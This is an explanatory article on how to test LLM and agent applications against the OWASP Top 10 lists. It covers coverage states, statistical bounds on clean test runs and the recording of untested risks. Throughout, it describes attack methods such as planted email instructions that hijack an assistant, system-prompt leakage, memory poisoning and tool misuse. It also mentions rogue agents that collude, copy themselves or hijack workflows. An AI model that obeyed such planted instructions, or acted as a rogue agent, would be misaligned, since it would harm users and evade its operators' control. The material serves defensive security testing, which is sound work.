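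Suppose a tester examined a shop's chatbot in November 2025. She sent it 50 requests for its instructions, used a program to compare each reply with the system prompt, found no match and marked LLM07 (System Prompt Leakage) as passed. In September 2026, the shop updates its records, sees that the category has become LLM08 (Hidden Context Exposure), and copies the pass to the new entry.

The new mark is wrong because she never made some of the requests and because her program could have missed disclosures in the replies she did get. One of the 50 replies may have fully described the chatbot's refund tool. Her program would have compared that reply with the system prompt, found no match and counted it as safe. She could check the replies again with a better program only if she had saved them. Retrieved policy text is even harder to check for because it varies by question, so she would need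 a record of what the application retrieved each time.

If the chatbot had revealed its system prompt in 2025 and nobody had altered it since, it would also fail a test for leaked text in 2026, because the wider category includes the narrower one. Whenever OWASP widens an entry, earlier failures still count, but an earlier pass covers only part of the new category.

The severity of a failure also needs reassessing. SecureFlag, a training platform for developers, says that a prompt's wording matters less than the lapses it reveals, such as an embedded password or a reliance on the model to enforce access rules. Invicti says that OWASP grades this entry from informational to critical, with the highest grade for cases where disclosure can lead to an attacker running code or taking large amounts of data. A chatbot leaks hidden context whether it recites a polite greeting or a database password,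 so the word "failed" alone is of little use to the shop.

Readers can tell from the new name that this entry has changed, but OWASP expanded others without renaming them. Improper Output Handling now also covers command-line terminals and code editors, where special character sequences in a model's output can control the display. Prompt Injection now also covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video. A tester who used only text in 2025 could carry forward a passing result without noticing that it doesn't cover these media.

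Vector and Embedding Weaknesses moved from LLM08 to LLM09, but its scope is unchanged according to Invicti, so an old mark should still be valid if the system is the same. Matching rows by name carries the mark over correctly, whereas matching by number would assign it to Hidden Context Exposure, the new LLM08.

### Mappings and pinned versions

Organisations often work with several lists and use a *crosswalk*, a table that links the entries of one list to those of another. The 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10 had such links inside each entry. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition replaces them with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks.

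The nine have different purposes. Three are published by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do to computer systems, ATLAS does the same for AI systems, and CWE catalogues weaknesses. The US standards agency NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, which applies that framework to generative AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls. The other three are OWASP's own Agentic Top 10, its list on data security, and its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a method for rating how severe a flaw is.

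The appendix is *version-pinned*, meaning that OWASP states which version of each framework it used. Without that information, a link can become wrong when either of the documents it connects changes, even if nobody has edited the link. A pinned link also becomes outdated, but the reader can see this and check what has changed since.

AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a mapping page in a collection of sample projects, cites the 2025 edition, but the codes in its table have no year, so the version is easily lost. Developers are to give each risk exactly one of these codes and list any others as further references. If a developer labels a tampered model file "LLM03" and later exports that record without the page, a colleague who uses the 2026 edition will take it for a case of Excessive Agency.

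Even the mappings between OWASP's own two lists use different editions of the LLM list. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, notes that each agentic entry maps to the 2025 numbering of the LLM list, whereas the appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps its new numbering to the agentic entries. Anyone using both mappings has to convert between the two editions. OWASP published a separate GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk on 1 September 2026, so users also need to record which version of that table they used.

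Pinning the edition of a list doesn't make related entries equivalent. OWASP's catalogue relates Prompt Injection (LLM01 in the 2025 edition) to goal manipulation. Goal manipulation and Tool Misuse have agent hijacking in common, and the catalogue relates Tool Misuse to Excessive Agency. Each link is sensible, but a tester who treated them all as equivalences would conclude that a test for Prompt Injection also covers Excessive Agency, and might never check the agent's permissions.

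### From seventeen threats to ten entries

OWASP released version 1.1 of the catalogue alongside the Agentic Top 10 and described the two as synchronised. The catalogue has 17 threats and the Top 10 has ten entries, so they can't match one to one. Some pairs are clear from the names, such as Memory Poisoning (T1) with ASI06 and Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks (T11) with ASI05. Other entries seem to cover several threats. Agent Communication Poisoning (T12) and Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse (T16) both fit Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, although a forged message and a flaw in the protocol that carries it need different tests.

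Repudiation and Untraceability (T8) covers agents whose actions nobody can reconstruct because the logs are missing or incomplete. The shorter list has no entry by that name. The problem may contribute to several of its entries, but a tester working from the ten names could easily leave out logging. OWASP's scoring system divides agentic risk differently and includes Agent Untraceability as a separate risk. An appendix to the scoring system's document maps its risks to the Agentic Top 10.

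The catalogue also shows how mappings can become outdated. One passage says OWASP added no new supply chain threat because the 2025 LLM list already covers supply chains, but the table of threats a few pages later includes Supply Chain Compromise as T17. The passage probably survived from an earlier version, and a reader who relied on it would leave T17 out of a crosswalk.

### What no category contains

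The web Top 10 allows a more exact check for gaps because OWASP publishes the CWE weakness types in each category. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks in which AI agents must find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The tasks include 185 weakness types, many of which are at the edges of the 2025 web list's categories or outside them.

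The same benchmark covers all ten categories of that list, but a table of those categories would leave out the weakness types that fall outside the list. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into ten classes of their own, modelled on OWASP's but with finer distinctions where needed.

These weakness types come from one benchmark, whose creators deliberately looked for variety. The types missing from the Top 10 may be rare in ordinary software, so the benchmark doesn't show what share of the flaws there fall outside the list. The finding also doesn't carry over to the AI lists. Some of their entries, such as Misinformation, don't correspond to a type of coding error, so counting CWE numbers would be a poor way to find what those lists omit.

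The main criticism of the AI lists' scope comes from a competing framework. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that OWASP's lists and other well-known frameworks each cover "only slices" of AI risk. They rate OWASP on seven dimensions and give it a "yes" only for AI security. They rate it "partial" for the AI lifecycle, agents and tools, and supply chains, and "no" for harmful content, media other than text, and combining these subjects in one framework.

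Cisco's own framework gets "yes" on all seven dimensions, which is unsurprising because its designers built it on several of them. The ratings date from December 2025, and the "no" for other media is now too harsh because the 2026 edition covers images, audio and video. The criticism about harmful content is stronger, since an application that produces abuse or dangerous instructions when a user asks for them has no obvious entry on either OWASP list.

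Cisco's framework is also more detailed than the OWASP lists. It has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, while the two OWASP lists have 20 entries combined. Direct prompt injection, for example, is one of four techniques under the objective of goal hijacking.

OWASP describes the LLM Top 10, like its web list, as a "standard awareness document" and tells readers not to confuse it with other frameworks. A short list is reasonable as an introduction, because a developer can remember ten risks and discuss them in a meeting, which hardly anyone will do with 112 subtechniques. But a tester who uses the list as a grid needs the detail that OWASP left out for brevity.

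A more detailed taxonomy would let that tester state more exactly which attacks she had tried, but its categories would still overlap. Cisco's table assigns each technique to one objective, but Chang and colleagues warn that a technique often serves several objectives or is one step in a longer attack. A tester using their framework would still need more than one row for EchoLeak.

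## What makes a category testable

A category is testable only if a test would probably give different results for a safe system and an unsafe one. This requires that the component carrying the risk exists, that the tester can reach its input, and that triggering the failure is safe and lawful. The tester also has to be able to observe the result, tell a failure from normal behaviour, and run enough trials. If any of these conditions is missing, the tester may still record passes, and readers won't be able to tell which ones are uninformative.

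### Six conditions for a meaningful test

OWASP's catalogue of agentic threats divides a single agent into an application, one or more models, the tools and services they call, and stores for long-term memory and retrieved documents. A system with several agents also has communication between them and sometimes a coordinating agent, so Insecure Inter-Agent Communication can't occur in a system with one agent. If a tester plants a false fact in a chatbot that keeps nothing between sessions, the fact will be gone the next day, but this is no evidence that the chatbot would handle a long-term memory safely if it had one. *AI security testing*, a page from OWASP's AI Exchange project, tells testers to start by listing every agent, tool, data source and external input, so that they can see which risks can arise.

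The attack must then reach the model. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a document to see whether the model obeys it. If the application's search never retrieves the document, the model never reads the instruction, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model resisted the attack. OWASP advises testers to load the document through the application's normal process and confirm that a search returns it before they look at the model's behaviour. *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) measures how well language models repair security flaws in three versions of an ordinary web application for course management. For tests that use a crafted input, Cheng also confirms first that the input reaches the relevant code.

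Outsiders often can't reach the input. OWASP acknowledges in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) that black-box testing does not suit every application. For a model built deeply into a company's processes, it suggests giving the tester some inside knowledge or running an assumed-breach test, in which the tester starts with access that an intruder might already have gained.

Some failures are dangerous to trigger. A tester should not use a real customer database to find out whether an agent will wipe it, and she also needs permission from any outside company whose model, tool or server the test would affect. Cheng's tests use fresh databases and temporary folders, so a successful attack destroys nothing of value. Without a test environment like this, the tester has to stop the agent before the harmful step, so she learns that the agent chose to delete the records but not whether the database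 would have blocked the deletion.

A tester will mistake a failure for good behaviour if it leaves no trace where the tester is looking. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi, 2026) describes an AI agent that tests web applications through a browser. A person types an instruction, such as to try opening another user's invoice, and the agent carries it out and reports whether it worked. On four applications with 47 known vulnerabilities, the agent detected between 78% and 95%, depending on the type of vulnerability.

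Those rates apply only to flaws that show up in a browser, for example as a redirect, an error message or a page that should have been locked. If an attacker can make the server send requests to a company's internal systems, or if the server encrypts its data weakly, the browser may show the same page as it would for a safe server. Pasupuleti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which more runs of their agent would not remove.

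Fuller records help but may not be enough. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare methods for auditing AI agents using three amounts of evidence: the configuration before a run, the partial record during it and the complete record afterwards. They point out that a thin record and a weak method produce the same low score, so an auditor can't tell from the score alone which to improve. On 126 failed runs with complete records, the best method picked the failed step as its first choice 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. An auditor who finds no fault in a complete record may therefore have missed one.

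The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a failure, which is harder to write for a language model than for a server. In one of OWASP's examples, a user gets a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price, and the harm depends partly on whether the quote is legally binding. OWASP therefore fails a system when the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, so two testers could grade the same transcript differently. A successful attack can still result in a pass if it triggers an alert and staff can respond in time.

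Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In the Red Teaming Guide, OWASP asks how a tester can distinguish ordinary error from an attacker's influence when a model is right more than 90% of the time. The best approach is probably to run the same tasks with and without the attack. Suppose a support agent normally sends 4 of every 100 tickets to the wrong department. If it misdirects 5 after the tester plants a misleading document, the result shows very little, but 40 would be clear evidence that the attack affected the agent.

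Cheng pairs forbidden actions, which should fail, with permitted ones, which should succeed. If the test included only forbidden actions, an application that rejected every request would look perfectly secure. Zhao and colleagues found a subtler problem in their own test data. In one set of agent configurations, the capability a task needed always came first, so a rule based only on order identified all 510 unnecessary capabilities with no errors. The rule worked only because of how the set was put together, and it would be useless on a real agent.

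A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so OWASP recommends running tests repeatedly and reporting rates instead of a single pass or fail. The test environment also adds variation. Pasupuleti and colleagues saw results fluctuate by 15% between runs on identical code, mainly because of network delays and container startup times, and reported averages over five runs.

### The ten agentic categories

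The table applies these conditions to the Agentic Top 10. Its contents are inferred from what each entry covers, with some support from OWASP's procedures for testing agents.

| Entry | Access needed | What counts as a failure | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Somewhere to put text that the agent will read | The agent takes a step that serves the planted text and not the user's request | There are many routes in, and some attacks take a long conversation |
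| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Harmless stand-ins for the tools, and a log of calls | A permitted call has a harmful effect that the task did not require | Each call may look legitimate on its own |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Test accounts with different permissions | A user obtains data or actions through the agent that the user's own account does not allow | The company has no written record of who should be able to do what |
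| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Build records, a list of components and a log of what the agent loads | The system accepts an altered or unapproved component | Suppliers hold the records, or nobody kept them |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An isolated copy of the place where the agent runs code | Code runs that the task did not require, or reaches beyond its permitted area | For a coding agent, running new code is normal |
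| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A way to add to the agent's memory, and later sessions in which to check it | Planted content changes a later answer or action | The effect may appear long after the test |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | The channel between the agents | An agent accepts a forged, altered or replayed message | Outsiders cannot reach the channel |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A copy of the connected systems | One fault spreads further than an agreed limit | A realistic copy is expensive |
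| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People who do the real job, and a comparison group | People approve harmful requests more often than an agreed rate | Studies with people are slow and need consent |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Complete records of long runs | The agent repeatedly acts against its assigned purpose | Drift may take longer than the test, and its cause may be unclear |

Testers can check a tool's permission controls separately from the model's behavior. OWASP recommends sending crafted tool calls directly to the software that checks permissions, bypassing the model. If a shop's refund tool accepts a forbidden refund this way, it has no working permission check, however often the chatbot refuses to issue one. A tester who only chats with the bot might never discover this, because its refusals keep the forbidden request from reaching the tool.

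Rogue Agents is probably the hardest entry to turn into a single test. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, a security vendor's summary of the list, describes the entry as including agents that collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows. A tester could give an agent the chance to copy itself, but if it didn't, that would be no evidence about collusion, which needs a second agent.

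### Four categories compared

Agent Goal Hijack is the easiest of the ten categories to start testing. For an email assistant, a tester can send a message to a test mailbox with an instruction to include a certain harmless word in any summary, then ask the assistant to summarise the mailbox. The assistant fails if the word appears in its summary because of that instruction. The test requires no source code, harms nobody, and has a clear rule for failure.

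For a fuller test, OWASP advises testers to start from a collection of known attacks, adapt them to the application, and pair each with an automatic check where possible. They should send the attacks through the same filters as real traffic, and through documents or tool outputs as well as the chat window. If an attack could trigger an action, OWASP says that checking for the action usually works better than scanning the model's reply. An outsider may be unable to do this, since an assistant can forward the mailbox to a stranger while writing an ordinary summary, and the outsider may see only the summary.

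Supply chain risks need a different kind of evidence because questioning a model may not reveal who trained it, whether the company downloaded the genuine file, or whether someone altered a software package before the release. A tampered component may also behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The tester needs build records that show where each component came from and which version went into the product. Agents also load tools while they run, so the records from the last release may be out of date.

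Cheng left Software Supply Chain Failures, a category in the 2025 web list, out of the course-management benchmark because it depends mainly on the choice of dependencies and on how developers build and deploy software. The benchmark consists of features inside the application, such as logging in or uploading an assignment, so it has no suitable place to test this category. Cheng mapped those features to the other nine categories, but the 26 security tests cover only seven of them, with none for Insecure Design or Authentication Failures.

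The omission is reasonable given what the benchmark measures, but supply chains can still be tested. OWASP suggests exercises in which the tester substitutes a different model or a tampered tool. If the company's systems load a harmless altered file without a warning, they would probably load a harmful one too. This tests whether the company checks what it installs, but the tester still needs the records to find out whether anything harmful is already installed.

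For Cascading Failures, the tester needs a copy of the connected systems, because a test on the live network could cause a real outage. In the earlier example of a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, each defence agent responds sensibly to the alert it receives, so testing the defence agents one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. The tester has to feed a false alert into the full copy and count how many services go down.

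A small copy of a company's system can produce a misleading pass. If the company runs 40 services and the copy has three, the damage can't spread beyond those three. The copy also needs realistic permissions and traffic, because an agent that can't shut down a service in the test environment may be able to do so in production.

Human-Agent Trust Exploitation depends on how people behave. A tester can confirm from the software that an agent asks for approval before making a payment, but not that the employee reads the request before clicking. OWASP suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusing information or a long run of requests can get an action past reviewers who would normally stop it. A company could measure this effect by giving two groups of employees the same requests, some of them harmful, putting only one group under pressure, and comparing their approval rates.

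Unlike software tests, these studies can require a company to deceive its own staff, because employees who are told that some requests are fake will check more carefully than usual. The company could get their general consent in advance without saying when the test will take place, though even that may make people more careful for a while.

### What a clean result supports

One confirmed failure proves that a system can fail. A run of passes is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the number of trials. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

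(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

After 60 clean trials, the tester can't rule out a failure rate of 5%. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. The approximation is rough for small numbers of trials. For ten, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

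The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a low rate can still matter if an attacker can keep trying. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 55% chance of passing a 60-trial test without a failure, yet an attacker who made 100 independent attempts on it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If her check catches only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × s). If it catches half, for example, 60 clean trials give a bound of 10%. The agent built by Pasupuleti and colleagues has an s of zero for server-side faults that never show up in the browser, so no number of clean trials would give a bound for those faults.

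Before relying on a pass, a tester can check that the test is able to fail. All 26 of Cheng's security tests failed on the unrepaired applications, so a pass after a repair means something changed. For an AI system, the tester could switch off a filter in a test copy and repeat the attacks. If the weakened copy also gets a perfect score, the score is not evidence that the filter works.

Adaptive attackers weaken the bound because p is the failure rate on the tester's attacks, and an attacker can choose others. Testing with sixty prompts from a public collection estimates how often the system fails on similar prompts. An adaptive attacker watches the system's responses, drops prompts that don't work and builds on those that partly work. The system might resist every prompt in the collection and still fail nearly every time on a prompt the attacker found after a week of trying.

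Longer conversations cause a similar problem. OWASP warns that resistance to single messages does not predict resistance over a whole session, since safeguards that work in the first exchange may fail by the tenth. So 60 single-message trials without a failure do not bound the failure rate for conversations, and the tester has to count each conversation as one trial.

When trials depend on one another, the effective value of n is smaller. Suppose the 60 prompts are six attacks, each reworded ten times, and every version of an attack gets the same result because the same filter catches it. The tester has in effect run six trials, and the exact bound is 39% instead of 5%. Usually the versions will agree only some of the time, so the right figure lies between the two. Repeating a prompt word for word adds even less if the application returns a stored reply each time.

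Studies with people quickly run into both problems. If 20 employees each see one harmful request and all reject it, the bound is still about 14%. The company could collect 200 decisions by showing each employee ten harmful requests, but anyone who spots the first is likely to be suspicious of the rest.

A clean result also applies only to the system that was tested. OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to repeat the test regularly. If the company gives the agent a new tool, the earlier 60 trials include no attempt to misuse it.

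### What OWASP's testing guides offer

OWASP's AI Testing Guide is the closest thing to a set of ready-made tests. It contains 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for work at an early stage.

Judging by the test titles, each of the ten categories in the LLM Top 10 has at least one obvious matching test, such as Resource Exhaustion for Unbounded Consumption and Hallucinations for Misinformation. The match for Hidden Context Exposure is titled Prompt Disclosure, which is closer to the narrower 2025 category.

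OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* divides a testing team's work into four phases. Testers first examine the model, then its implementation, including guardrails and retrieved data. They next examine the system's other components and supply chain, and finally how agents, people and business processes interact at runtime.

The table matches both guides to the agentic categories. The matches are inferences from the test titles and phase summaries, and a test may cover more than its title suggests.

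| Entry | Closest titles in the AI Testing Guide | Closest phase in the Red Teaming Guide |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt Injection; Indirect Prompt Injection | Implementation |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Capability Misuse; Plugin Boundary Violations | System |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | No close match | System |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply Chain Tampering | System |
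| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Unsafe Outputs, in part | System |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Embedding Manipulation, in part | Implementation |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | No close match | Runtime |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | No close match | Runtime |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Over-Reliance on AI | Runtime |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Agentic Behavior Limits; Goal Alignment | Runtime |

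A matching phase gives a tester a place to start, but not a procedure. OWASP calls the Red Teaming Guide a "high-level, introductory primer" and says it offers a concise list of techniques rather than full methodologies. The guide came out in January 2025, more than ten months before the Agentic Top 10, so OWASP could not have organised it around that list, though it does have an appendix of tasks for testing agents.

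OWASP's AI Exchange page fills some of the gaps. For systems with several agents, it recommends altering messages and impersonating agents, which covers much of Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. It also recommends provoking tool errors and sending tasks to the wrong agent, a reasonable first step towards testing for cascades. Testers have to decide how deep to go and how many attacks to use, since OWASP asks them to set minimum criteria in advance but gives no general figure.

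The newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual, listed on OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page, may be more practical. It has eight phases. According to NeuralTrust (2026), an AI security company that contributed to it, the manual was open for public comment in July and refers to both Top 10 lists. Its measures include the attack success rate, the false-positive rate and pass@k, which here would be the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k reflects the risk from a persistent attacker better than a per-attempt success rate does.

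Commercial test suites need checking against the list they claim to follow. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI* (2026), Airia, which sells AI security testing, says its attack library lets customers test every category of the agentic list, but the ten risks the article goes through are those of the 2025 LLM list. OWASP asks testers to report untested threat categories as separate findings, which they can only do if they started from the right list.

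## The different reasons a risk goes untested, and how to record them

Even when a tester lists an untested category as a separate finding, the customer can't tell from the word "untested" what to do next. If the entry is Memory and Context Poisoning, the customer may need to pay for more testing, let the tester open a second session, or do nothing because the agent has no memory.

OWASP's advice on using its web list as a standard doesn't define any marks for coverage. But a note in hamcodes' *web security testing guide checklist*, a copy of OWASP's checklist for testing websites, suggests filling the status column with values "similar to" Pass, Fail and N/A. A tester who used only those three would have to mark every untested item N/A. The eight states below are therefore working definitions, not OWASP terms.

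### Eight coverage states

| State | What it means | Who acts next | What would change the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with a finding | The tester ran a suitable test and the system failed it. | The developers, who repair the system | A repair and a clean retest |
| Tested without a finding | The tester ran a suitable test and saw no failure. | Nobody, until something changes | A new model, prompt, tool or permission, or a wider definition of the category |
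| Partly tested | The tester tried some routes or components, saw no failure, and left others untried. | The tester | Tests of the remaining parts |
| Not yet tested | The risk applies, is in the remit and is testable, but the tester has run no test. | The tester | A first test |
| Not applicable | The system lacks the component that the risk needs. | The system's owner, who reports any new component | The arrival of that component |
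| Out of scope | The risk applies and someone could test it, but this tester's remit excludes it. | The customer, who widens the remit or hires another tester | A wider remit |
| Untestable under the given access | The risk is in the remit, but no test possible with this tester's access, environment and permissions could tell a safe system from an unsafe one. | The system's owner, who can grant more | Better access, a safe copy of the system, or permission |
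| Governance-level | The evidence lies in an organisation's decisions, contracts, staffing and records. | An auditor, or the manager responsible | An audit, or a change in those arrangements |

The second state has a clumsy name because "passed" would overstate the result. The tester should record the number of trials with the mark.

"Partly tested" is of little use without a list of what was not tested. Two testers could both write it beside Agent Goal Hijack when one had tried only hostile chat messages and the other only poisoned documents. If either finds a failure, the mark becomes "tested with a finding". The other routes remain untested, though, and fixing the route that failed may not protect them.

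"Governance-level" describes how someone has to examine a risk, but not whether anyone has. An auditor who has read the contracts should add the outcome, such as "audited with a finding". Without it, a reader could mistake an unexamined risk for one that an auditor has cleared.

### Five questions in order

A tester can find the right state by asking five questions and stopping at the first one that settles it.

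1. Does the risk apply to this system? If not, the state is not applicable.
2. Does the tester's remit include it? If not, it is out of scope.
3. Where does the evidence lie? If it lies in decisions, contracts or staffing, the risk is governance-level.
4. Could a test with this access show a failure? If not, the risk is untestable under the given access.
5. Has the tester run the test? The answer separates not yet tested, partly tested, and tested with or without a finding.

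The tester should first ask whether the risk applies to the system, because a wrong answer here wastes the most effort. If a tester writes "out of scope" beside Insecure Inter-Agent Communication for a system with only one agent, the customer may hire a second tester to look for messages that don't exist. But an outsider often can't answer this question alone. For example, a tester may not be able to tell from a chat window whether an assistant keeps a long-term memory, so they have to ask the owner and record who gave the answer. If nobody knows, the tester should assume that the risk applies.

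The third question can be confusing because software also produces records. A build log, which lists the components in a release, counts as technical evidence here because an engineer can rerun the build and compare the results. A record of the meeting at which a company chose its supplier can't be checked this way.

A tester who stops early leaves the later questions unanswered. An out-of-scope category may also be untestable with the tester's current access. A customer who pays to widen the scope could discover that the tester also needs an account, a test environment or another company's consent.

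### Supply chain, seen by four testers

Imagine an insurer with an assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims. The assistant uses a model file from a public website, about 200 open-source packages and an address-lookup tool that another company runs.

The insurer hires an outside red team to test all ten entries of the LLM Top 10 through the public chat window. Supply Chain (LLM04 in the 2026 edition) applies to the assistant and is in scope, but the team can't tell from the replies whether someone altered the model file before the insurer installed it. The team asks for the build records and the insurer declines, so the team marks the category "untestable under the given access". If the contract had covered only prompt injection, the right mark would have been "out of scope", and the insurer would have had to change the contract as well as grant access before the team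 could test the category.

A build engineer at the insurer has the access that the red team lacked. She compares the model file and every package with the checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) that the publishers released, and finds no mismatch. She then puts a harmlessly altered model file in a test copy of the build system, which installs it without a warning. She marks the risk "tested with a finding". If she had stopped after the checksums, she should have marked it "partly tested", because matching checksums show that the insurer has the files the publishers released, but not that those files are safe or that the insurer would notice a bad one later.

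A procurement auditor reads the insurer's contract with the address-lookup company and asks who approved it. The auditor finds that the contract doesn't require the company to tell the insurer about a security breach. Testers could not have found this by attacking the assistant. The auditor marks the category "governance-level, audited with a finding".

The fourth tester examines a different system, at a research institute that trained a small model on its own data and wrote all the surrounding software itself. The tester marks the entry not applicable because it concerns third-party components. That mark would rarely be justified in practice, because the institute almost certainly used a third-party operating system, compiler and mathematical libraries, any of which could contain a flaw. The tester could more easily defend a narrower claim, for example that the model loads no outside tools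 while it runs.

With that caveat, each tester has applied the definitions correctly, and the first three examined the same version of the same assistant. A statement such as "supply chain risk is untestable" therefore can't be judged true or false until someone specifies the system, the tester and the access. If the insurer combines the reports, it should keep three separate rows, because the engineers have to add a check to the build, the procurement department has to renegotiate a contract, and the red team's mark still correctly describes what an outsider can learn from the chat window.

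### Where the states run together

"Untestable" is the most convenient of the eight marks for everyone involved, because it makes a choice look like a technical limit. Suppose the red team can't test for cascading failures because the insurer has no copy of its connected systems, and building one would cost €80,000. A test is possible, but the insurer has decided not to pay for it. That may be sensible, but a reader who sees only "untestable" will probably assume that no other tester could test the risk either.

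The correct mark depends on why the risk went untested. If the insurer excluded cascades from the contract, they are out of scope. If the contract included them but the insurer later refused to build a copy for testing, they are untestable under the access given, and the tester should record the refusal and the price. If the team never asked for a copy, it should write "not yet tested", because it doesn't know what access it could have had.

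Having time for only a few trials doesn't make a risk untestable either. A tester with time for only 60 conversations can run them, report the number, and explain how many more the customer would need for a stronger result.

Governance-level risks usually also have a technical part. Suppose the insurer's assistant may pay claims of up to €500 without approval but needs an employee to approve larger ones. A tester can send a €600 payment directly to the payment software without an approval and see whether it goes through. Whether the approval is a meaningful check depends on staffing. If one employee has to decide 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each, and an auditor can learn this from the rota without touching the software.

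Logging is also only partly testable. OWASP says that a source code analyser can look for missing logging but may be unable to determine whether the application logs critical breaches. Penetration testers may learn only that they set off an incident response in a test environment, which companies rarely monitor as closely as the real one. OWASP warned in an older checklist that penetration tests alone do little to identify operational and management vulnerabilities. A tester who marked all of logging as governance-level would skip the source code checks, and marking it all as tested would imply that someone responds to the alarms.

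"Not applicable" is also ambiguous when a feature exists but is switched off. An agent with its memory disabled can't store a poisoned fact, but an administrator could enable the memory later, perhaps without knowing that anyone had relied on the setting. It is safer to record the risk as applicable and the setting as a control, which a tester can check by trying to make the agent remember something. "Not applicable" then covers only systems that have no memory to enable.

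The problem in all of these cases is that one category can be in several states at once. ConstantX, a company that evaluates agents in an isolated environment, gives a real example on its page *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. Under Rogue Agents, it tests planted code but says that gradual drift requires observation over a much longer period. A single mark for Rogue Agents would be wrong about either planted code or gradual drift.

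The remedy is to divide a category into sub-risks until each row has a single state. For the insurer's supply chain, that might mean separate rows for the model file, the software packages, the address-lookup tool and the supplier contracts. Splitting further would add work but no information, so one row is enough for all 200 packages if the engineer ran the same check on each and got the same result. A category that is already in a single state, such as inter-agent messages in a system with one agent, doesn't need to be divided.

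### Three older vocabularies

People who check software configurations, track known vulnerabilities and assess accessibility have all had to decide how to record a list item that has no ordinary result. Their solutions differ, partly because they describe different things.

**XCCDF** is a file format for security checklists that a program can run, such as a list of settings every company laptop should have. Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) wrote version 1.2 for NIST. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* defines nine possible results for each rule. Four of them concern rules that have neither passed nor failed, and correspond closely to the distinctions above:

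- *notapplicable*: the rule does not fit the target, for example because it concerns a feature that nobody installed.
- *notselected*: the person who set up the assessment left the rule out.
- *notchecked*: the program did not evaluate the rule, typically because the rule has no automatic check or needs one that the program does not support.
- *error*: the program could not finish, for example because it ran with insufficient privileges.

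The remaining results are *pass*, *fail*, *unknown*, *informational* and *fixed*. NIST also lets one rule have several results when a system has several parts of the same kind. For example, a firewall with three network interfaces can have three results for one rule, which is the same idea as splitting a category into sub-risks.

In XCCDF, an auditor can override the program's result for rules that need a person's judgement. The auditor has to keep the old result beside the new one and add an explanation, the time and the name of whoever authorised the change. In NIST's example, an auditor changes a fail to a pass because the system protects a setting more strictly than the rule expected. Auditors can use the override to record evidence from manual procedures, although XCCDF has no separate result for governance-level items.

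Much of this detail disappears when a program calculates a score. NIST's default method leaves out rules marked *notapplicable*, *notchecked*, *notselected* or *informational*, but counts those marked *error* as failures. If six of ten equally weighted rules pass, the score is 100 when the other four are marked *notchecked* but 60 when they are marked *error*, even though the program has confirmed six rules in both cases.

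**VEX**, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, lets a supplier tell customers whether a known vulnerability affects a product. The four statuses are not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a document from the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds five standard justifications for "not affected":

| Justification | Example |
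|---|---|
| The component is not present. | A product contains no Java, so a flaw in the Java library Log4j cannot affect it. |
| The vulnerable code is not present. | The component is there, but the program that built the product removed the faulty function. |
| The vulnerable code is not in the execution path. | A product uses an encryption library only to generate random numbers and never calls the faulty part. |
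| An attacker cannot control the vulnerable code. | The network ports an attack needs are disabled, and the user has no way to enable them. |
| Built-in protections already exist. | The ports are open, but a firewall that the user cannot change blocks access to them. |

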